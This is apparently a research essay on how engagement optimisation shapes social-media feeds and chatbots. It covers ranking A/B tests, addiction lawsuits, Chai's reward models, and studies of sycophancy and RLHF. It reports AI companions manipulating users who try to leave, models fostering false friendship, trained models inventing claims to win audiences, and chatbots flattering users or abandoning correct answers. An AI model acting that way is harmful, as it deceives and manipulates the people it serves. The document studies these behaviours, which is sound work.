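Posts compete for places in the feed, so they affect one another's chances of being shown, as Garson's theory requires. But showing a post to more people doesn't produce another post like it, so a style of posting gets a selected function only when people write more posts in that style because earlier ones spread. This can happen quickly because authors can see how many views and replies their posts got.

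Companies also select among ranking models, keeping the ones that win A/B tests. The effect that decides a test may differ from the actions the model predicts. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms use these tests to find the ranking that best brings users back, so a model that predicts clicks well could still fail. In the 2025 journal version of their study, they describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using people's survey answers about posts to help rank them can raise the return rate.

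An effect can therefore be selected for among posts but not among ranking models. Insults may become common because they draw replies, while the company keeps the ranking model that promotes them because it finds videos better. There would then be selection of the model's tendency to promote insults, but not selection for it.

### YouTube and watch time

YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded uploaders for misleading titles and thumbnails. Drawing clicks was a selected function of these thumbnails, and uploaders often intended it, but YouTube wanted people to find videos they would enjoy. In March 2012 it began to favour videos that kept people watching, and in October it extended the change to search results. The company explained that time spent watching is a better sign of value than a click. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who led the work, wrote in 2021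 that views immediately fell by 20 per cent.

In late 2012 YouTube's managers set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day, which the site reached in 2016. Raising watch time was therefore an intended function of the recommender. It was also a selected function if, as seems likely, engineers kept the changes that raised it.

YouTube did not intend to promote conspiracy theories. In 2019 Mark Bergen reported for Bloomberg that employees had warned managers for years about false and extreme videos. One employee grouped videos from the far right into a hypothetical category and found that it would rank with music, sport and video games for engagement. A person close to the executives didn't recall seeing this exercise. The exercise shows that such videos held people's attention, but not that recommendations had led people to them, or that a ranking model had ever performed better in a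 test by promoting them. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos of this kind, which suggests that it could do without any watch time they added.

### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts by how likely they were to lead to "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. He said research linked such contact to well-being, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. The company measured success in points. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment 30, according to documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to the *Wall Street Journal*.

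The documents, which the newspaper described in September 2021, show that staff also hoped, less publicly, that the new ranking would reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares during 2017. More interaction was thus an intended effect whichever motive mattered most, and the company judged later changes by it.

Facebook's researchers then found that the ranking was having "unhealthy side effects" on political posts and news. A political party in Poland told the company that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80 per cent because of the new algorithm. This is unusually direct evidence of selection among styles, because the party's staff saw which posts spread and made more like them. They did this deliberately, so spreading the party's message was both an intended and a selected function of the negative posts. But the party controlled only its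 posts, so its intentions don't show what Facebook meant the ranking to do.

In 2020, Facebook staff proposed removing a component that promoted posts likely to be reshared many times. Zuckerberg accepted this for posts about politics and health but, according to an internal note, would not extend the change if it materially reduced the company's measure of "meaningful social interactions". Facebook therefore seems to have kept the component for other posts partly because of its effect on that measure. If the component raised the measure by spreading angry posts, spreading them was a selected function, even though the managers had only asked for more interaction.

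Another internal result points the other way. Facebook had given the angry emoji five times the weight of a like, and in September 2020 it cut this weight to zero. The *Washington Post* reported, also from Haugen's documents, that users then saw less misinformation and violent content but were as active as before, so that source of anger, at least, was not keeping people on the site. Facebook's spokespeople argued that any ranking method can promote some objectionable posts, and that a change to the feed did not cause the world's divisions. This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but the party in Poland needed only a small advantage to change its habits.

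### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Outsiders can rarely compare a company's ranking with an alternative, but Milli and colleagues did so in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers obtained the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order, without knowing which feed a tweet came from. They described the emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

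Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, this moves an average tweet to about the 68th percentile. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

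Participants said they liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked the ranked political tweets less than those in the plain feed, by 0.18. Yet Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Ranking therefore increased what Twitter measured, partly by showing people posts they said they didn't want.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test for whether users come back, but readers reported more of all four emotions. Strong feelings of any kind may bring people back, or the test results may have depended on something else, such as better coverage of people's hobbies. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it compared feeds at one moment.

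### Turning hostility down

If hostile posts had helped ranking models outperform alternatives in tests, we would expect people to use a platform less when such posts disappear. Researchers can now use browser extensions to rearrange a platform's feed without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, a revised version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. For a week during the 2024 US election campaign, a language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

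People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. But time spent, likes and reshares did not change significantly. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. This suggests that hostile posts may have been selected because they were political, as the green balls in Sober's toy were selected because they were small.

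The study was too small to settle whether hostility raises engagement. The differences in likes and reshares mostly went in the direction one would expect if it did, but they could be due to chance. For example, the reshare rate was 1.07 per cent in the group that saw more hostile posts and 0.52 per cent in its control group.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger experiment. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to either the ordinary feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity, compassion or reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, or posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value.

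Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents and support for political violence didn't measurably change. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the feeds with added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

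The result for X is hard to explain if its ranking already held attention as well as any could. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume a platform has reached the point where any social improvement would lose it business. The fall on Facebook better fits the view that it had reached that point, although some of the alternatives changed much more about the feed than how hostile it was. The extension also worked only on computers, whereas most people read their feeds on phones.

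Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by their co-author George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others that provides evidence that toxic posts attract engagement. This suggests that hostility can sometimes help a platform. Whether it does may depend on the platform and the kind of hostility, and may change over time. Even a perfect experiment in 2024 couldn't show why a company had kept a ranking model in 2016.

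### How much users' own demand explains

Perhaps users get divisive posts because they want them. People choose whom to follow, and those choices shape even a feed without an algorithm. Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many critics had thought that YouTube's recommendations drew them there.

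Their own data partly support this argument. They built a third feed from the tweets each participant said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own party and about as many on the opposing one, so some of the demand for hostility is deliberate. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents that people would have welcomed.

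Experiments that turn the algorithm off also seem to favour this explanation. Before the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility towards opponents didn't detectably change. Other experiments in the same project removed reshares or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, also without a measurable effect on polarization.

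Turning a feed algorithm on can have a different effect from turning it off. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their views. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility between parties.

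The likely reason is that people in the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and would still have seen their posts after returning to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure. But if this explanation is right, the ranking helped shape what users wanted, and researchers running a later experiment would treat those wants as the users' own.

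Whether the demand came first matters little to a theory of selected function. People needed handkerchiefs before Kleenex existed, and that need gave the tissue its new function. Similarly, if people's taste for attacks on opponents explains why such attacks spread, that taste is part of the selection rather than an alternative to it. The taste does matter for blame, because a company supplying what people want on reflection differs from one exploiting a habit they regret.

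### What designers knew

The most contested unintended effect is compulsive use. Aza Raskin, who designed infinite scroll in 2006, told the BBC in 2018 that he hadn't set out to addict people and felt guilty about the result. Infinite scroll saves users a click but also removes a point at which they might have stopped. A company can therefore adopt it for users' convenience and keep it because people stay longer.

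In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, Isola (2026) argues that addictive design is a property of a service as a whole, not of any single feature. Scrolling and autoplay keep a session going, notifications start a new one, and the recommender supplies posts that are only sometimes rewarding. Users can't predict when the next good post will come, so they keep looking, much as slot machine players keep playing.

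In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard a case against Meta and Google's YouTube brought by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jurors had to ignore the content and consider features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds (Hindustan Times, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). Kaley's lawyers had to prove only that negligence was a substantial factor in her troubles, not that it was the only cause.

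On 25 March the jury found, though not unanimously, that both companies were negligent. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors also found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. They awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment for "malice, oppression or fraud". Under California law, malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the verdict doesn't imply that anyone wanted children to become addicted.

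Zuckerberg denied in court that Meta had sought to increase screen time. Straight Arrow News, in *Jury finds Meta, YouTube responsible for California teen's addiction to social media*, quotes his explanation: "If you make your product better, then people will use it more." On this account, Meta aimed to improve the product, and more screen time was only a sign that it had. That may be an honest description of his intentions. But if Meta's teams kept whichever version increased screen time, the selected function of their changes was to increase it, whether or not the product got better.

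Meta appealed the jury verdict in July and denies that it designed its platforms to hook young people without concern for their well-being, as BNN Bloomberg reports in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube also appealed, as ABC News reported a few days later in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The outcome could affect more than 1,600 related cases.

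The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and puts less weight on what a company knew or wanted. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the law makes platforms responsible "for the effects they can have on their users". In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless feed and autoplay put users into "autopilot mode". The Commission asked TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and change its recommender, or risk a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual revenue, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

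In July the Commission made similar demands of Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, notes that these findings were also preliminary and that Meta could be fined up to $12 billion. On 6 November the Commission turned to the content of TikTok's feed. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) describes the Commission's concern that the recommender exposes children and vulnerable users to harmful material. TikTok rejected this claim too.

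### Which effects are functions

Artiga's table of intended and reproduced effects separates results that the public debate tends to run together.

| Effect | Did someone with control intend it? | Did people keep or copy the thing because of it? | Nearest of Artiga's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking raises watch time or interaction | Yes | Very probably, through A/B tests | Hammer |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking improves well-being | Yes, according to Zuckerberg | No good evidence | Amulet |
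| Negative posts spread a party's message | Yes, the party in Poland did | Yes, on the party's account | Hammer |
| Ranking models spread hostile posts | Probably not at first | Possibly at Facebook; doubtful on X | Totem pole or rock |
| Endless feeds and autoplay cause compulsive use | Disputed | Plausible but unproven | Totem pole, or hammer if intended |

The warnings from Facebook's researchers affect the fourth row. Once managers had read the warnings, they could no longer spread hostile posts unknowingly. Whether continuing despite a known side effect amounts to intending it is a separate question.

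Compulsive use is harder to classify because it is both a harm and a means of raising engagement. Infinite scroll might keep people on a site by saving them effort, by making it hard to stop, or both. In internal surveys that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, about one in eight Facebook users reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work or relationships. The surveys are evidence of what the company knew, but not of why it kept any feature. To learn that, we would need A/B tests of the feature and a survey of whether the users in them had wanted to stop. If most of the extra minutes came from users who had wanted to stop, compulsion would explain the feature's success, and causing it would be a selected function even if every designer had only meant to save users a click.

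## Engagement-seeking in chatbots

A feed can only rank posts that already exist, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time, so a company that wants longer conversations can look for the kinds of reply that keep people talking. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, did this and published the results.

### Chai's experiment

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argued that social chatbots should above all be engaging and entertaining. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. GPT-J generated several possible replies to each message, usually four, and a reward model chose the one the user saw.

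The reward model was trained on records of earlier conversations on the app. One version predicted whether the user would keep writing after a reply, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

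| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in return rate on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user goes on writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, the average conversation grew by up to 70 per cent.

Holding users' attention was both the intended and the selected function of these reward models. Chai built them for that purpose, and it ran the month-long test only on versions that had lengthened conversations more than the previous best. Irvine and colleagues didn't report which features made the winning replies engaging. But if the reward model had come to favour cliffhangers because they had kept earlier users talking, keeping users talking would have been the cliffhangers' selected function, even if nobody at Chai knew about the preference.

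The table also shows that engagement includes separate effects. The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back a month later. Whether a company keeps a feature could therefore depend on whether it measures minutes of use or return rates.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI denies that it wants to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But in the same statement, it said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

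That November the *New York Times* published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The Decoder also reports that Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October, and that the company wanted 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to an overeager, flattering version that spring, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

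The public statement and the reporting are consistent, because a company can refuse to maximise time spent and still choose versions by whether people return. OpenAI treats the return rate as a sign of usefulness, much as Zuckerberg treated screen time as a sign of a better product. But a user who returns because ChatGPT fixed her spreadsheet raises the rate as much as one who returns because it praised her poem. If OpenAI keeps the versions that more people return to, bringing people back can become the selected function of the praise, even if managers only meant the return rate to measure usefulness.

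Advertising has since given OpenAI another reason to care how much people use ChatGPT. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a "code red" memo that advertising would wait while they improved ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). But in January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, for adults in the United States on the free tier and the cheaper Go subscription. It also promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." According to a commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026), this promise is harder to keep than OpenAI's others about advertising.

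The test went ahead, and OpenAI said the ad revenue would help pay for the two cheaper tiers. Ad prices soon fell. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a leaked document from late March with prices as low as $15 per thousand views, a quarter of the original rate. Advertisers can now pay for views or clicks, according to OpenAI's help pages.

Charging advertisers by view rewards OpenAI for every extra answer, while charging by click favours conversations in which people are ready to buy, so a short exchange about running shoes may earn more than a long one about loneliness. These incentives alone don't establish selection. That would require a record of OpenAI choosing a version of ChatGPT because it brought in more advertising money, and these reports contain no such record.

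### Companion apps and goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of records, and more often in long conversations. They then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. The researchers then classified the replies.

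Five of the six apps replied manipulatively, an average of 37.4 per cent of the time: PolyBuzz 59 per cent, Talkie 57, Replika 31, Character.ai 26.5 and Chai 13.5. The sixth, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' mental health, never did.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, at random, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the results with the frequency of each tactic in the apps. (Some replies used more than one tactic.)

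| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something left to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

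All five tactics kept people writing. The hint worked best because it made them curious, while some other tactics drew angry replies. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

The audit shows that the apps have the trait, and the experiments show its immediate effect on users. Neither shows that the trait exists because of that effect. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it came from optimisation or developers' instructions, or was a by-product of fine-tuning, and whether the designers know about it.

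The study's figures give some reason to doubt that these replies were selected for keeping users from leaving. The hint was the most effective tactic and didn't make people significantly more inclined to quit, yet the apps used it less than half as often as "You're leaving already?". They also used the needy reply more often than the hint, although it was the least effective of the five tactics and put people off. Chai, which had published its methods for prolonging conversations, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. A simpler explanation for some replies is that the characters imitate romantic fiction, where lovers seize each other by the arm. These figures are weak evidence, however, because an app may never have tried the better tactics, and people's intentions after reading about a fictional company may not match what they do.

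Later research supports parts of this account. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This correlation may not be causal, because people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to flirt and to continue.

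*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) describes companions that express concern when a user has been away, and a Replika character that reacts happily when the user buys it something. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) cites dialogue limits as an example of how platforms are starting to make money from engagement. This gives companies a motive to keep whatever prolongs a conversation. But manipulation can also drive customers away. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) began avoiding platforms that use manipulative goodbyes after learning about the tactic.

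### Testing models without users

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models directly in *DarkBench*, using 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of undesirable behaviour and three models to judge the replies. One kind was "user retention", which they defined as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It appeared in 77 per cent of the relevant replies on average, ranging from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B.

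These figures show that the models had the trait when someone tried to bring it out, but not how often it appears in ordinary use. Companies have since replaced the models. Despite the category's name, nobody measured whether friendly replies made users stay. Kran and colleagues chose their categories mainly by considering what would benefit a subscription business, so this link was an assumption.

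### Selection by a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) built selection into their experiment. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions of each message. The researchers discarded the less popular version and fine-tuned the model to imitate the other. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

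Audiences then usually preferred the trained models' messages to those of the original models, though never by much. Qwen's posts had the largest advantage, with audiences choosing them 57.5 per cent of the time. But the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, according to another model that compared them with the news stories. In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, by El and Zou's count.

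El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training methods, and the rise in deception was only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of pitches. At least for sales, the gain in appeal carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 choices.

This experiment comes closer than the others to showing selection because of an effect. The models learned to imitate messages because audiences had liked them, so pleasing the audience was a selected function of whatever made those messages win. The falsehoods didn't necessarily have this function. The simulated people judged the messages without seeing the product description or news story, so they couldn't prefer a claim for being false, only for being attractive, and the model had invented some of the attractive claims. As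 with the green balls in Sober's toy, there may have been selection of falsehood but selection for vivid or specific detail.

Two of the results fit this explanation. With the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, but its success hardly changed. Llama's posts became more popular even as their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8 per cent to between 5.5 and 6.6 per cent, depending on the method. Invention was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give audiences pairs of messages that are equally vivid but differ in accuracy.

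### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users can also affect whether a model survives by objecting to its removal, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI restored the model, but in January 2026 it announced that it would retire it on 13 February. By then 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. That percentage understates the model's appeal if free-tier users, who were the majority, could no longer select it. Users protested again, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold, but OpenAI did not change its decision.

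Suppose that users' attachment is what saved GPT-4o the first time. OpenAI spared something that already existed, as the farmer did with Boorse's buzzing hornet, but it also had to keep loading copies of the model onto servers, much as a manufacturer keeps producing a brand of tissue. After August, it did so because of how people had responded to earlier copies. That seems to meet Millikan's condition that people copy a thing because of what its predecessors did. A model could therefore gain the function of sustaining attachment in this way, without any change to its parameters.

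Whether GPT-4o did so depends on what persuaded OpenAI. Restoring the model preserved all its traits, so we can't infer from the decision which ones mattered. The decision also doesn't show that OpenAI wanted people to be attached, since the company may have wanted only to stop losing subscribers.

The evidence is better for warmth, because GPT-4o's admirers influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI made those models warmer because of them, the trait has outlasted the model that made it popular. Its selected function is then whatever GPT-4o's warmth did to win those users over, which may have been comforting them or making routine work more pleasant.

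## Agreeableness in chat models

Agreeableness concerns what a reply endorses, whatever its tone, so it differs from the warmth praised by users who wanted GPT-4o back. A doctor can kindly tell a patient that he is wrong about his symptoms, and a surly mechanic can agree with everything a customer suggests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic AI as a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. That definition includes a goal, whereas the usual tests measure only what a model writes.

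### Measuring agreement

Most tests of agreeableness check whether a model endorses a false claim, drops a correct answer under pressure, or validates something the user has done. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for the first two behaviors.

To test how models respond to false claims, Sharma and colleagues asked factual questions and added a hesitant wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is [wrong answer] but I'm really not sure". This lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent, with Llama 2 affected most. They also asked for analyses of famous poems but named the wrong poet. The models often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked directly. When the researchers challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude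 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. They counted apologies and wrong answers separately because an apology doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

Testing whether a model validates bad conduct is harder, because there is no set of correct answers to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided against the poster, 11 models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed the user's actions far more often than human advisers, who did so 39 per cent of the time.

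The study's best-known result is that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be an average difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit cases was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. For the requests for advice and the harmful statements, the rates leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side. A typical model gave only 885 clear replies to the 3,027 requests for advice. When the researchers counted the unclear replies in different ways, models still endorsed actions more often than people did. According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the tests ran from March to August 2025, so they covered an earlier generation of models.

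Because agreement can also be right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. They use a language model to classify the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or impossible to check, and then to grade the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply fails if it doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader's verdicts matched those of the majority of human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test replies. Counting only inappropriate agreement is better for questions about selection, because raters who prefer agreement with true claims may be rewarding accuracy.

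### Whether people reward it

Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply of each pair. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choice. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful replies.

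Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to the same collection and two others. Each figure in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Data | Who chose | All claims | True factual claims | Mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
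| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, raters preferred agreement much more strongly when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Visitors to Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, while the annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred replies that resisted mistaken moral claims. The differences might come from the raters, their instructions or the conversations they saw. Whether training rewards flattery therefore depends partly on whose preferences a company uses. Feedback from ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is probably most like Chatbot Arena's, since both come from ordinary users judging replies to their own messages.

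Cheng and colleagues studied whether agreement also makes people want to use a model again. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People told they were justified rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13 per cent higher. Across this and two other experiments, people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise.

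These results don't establish that people prefer flattery to honest, balanced advice. The alternative to the flattering model was one that condemned the participants' behaviour, and they may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the praise. There was no neutral version, though Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, which may not match how often they would come back.

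The experiments help separate the effects of agreement from those of warmth. In one, 804 people read replies that were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. People rated affirming replies as better and were more willing to return after reading them, but tone had no clear effect of its own on either measure. Some of GPT-4o's admirers may also have been responding more to its agreement than to the warmth they praised.

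### Whether training amplifies it

A preference among raters affects a model only if training picks it up. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. They assume that training finds the best compromise between earning high scores from the reward model and staying close to the original model. The probability of each reply then becomes

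new probability = old probability × e^(β*r*) / mean e^(β*r*),

where *r* is the reply's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. The mean is over the original model's replies. This is the replicator rule, with e^(β*r*) in place of the rate of reproduction.

Now suppose that a user has stated a false belief. Let *p* be the share of the original model's replies that agree with it, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average values of e^(β*r*) among the replies that agree and those that correct the user. Training changes the share that agree by

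*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / mean e^(β*r*).

Agreement therefore spreads if *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀ and declines if *m*₁ is smaller. For example, if 20 per cent of replies agree at first and β is 1, the share rises to about 40 per cent when every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction, and falls to about 8 per cent when every agreeing reply scores one point less. Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), training has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with such mistakes at first. The exponential gives extra weight to high scores, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make agreement spread even when corrections score better on average.

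Shapira and colleagues then checked how public reward models score real replies. For each question on which the user was mistaken, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

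The same procedure can therefore strengthen or weaken the trait. Sharma and colleagues had already found that optimising replies against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. But the effects don't necessarily cancel out. When Shapira and colleagues compared two versions of a model on all the questions, the version trained with reinforcement learning agreed with more mistakes than the one trained without it.

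Even when raters score agreement higher, they may not be trying to reward agreement itself. A rater who shares the user's mistake will think a correction is wrong, and so will favor the reply that agrees with the user while trying to reward truth. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement and expect it to be strongest when people rate replies to their own messages.

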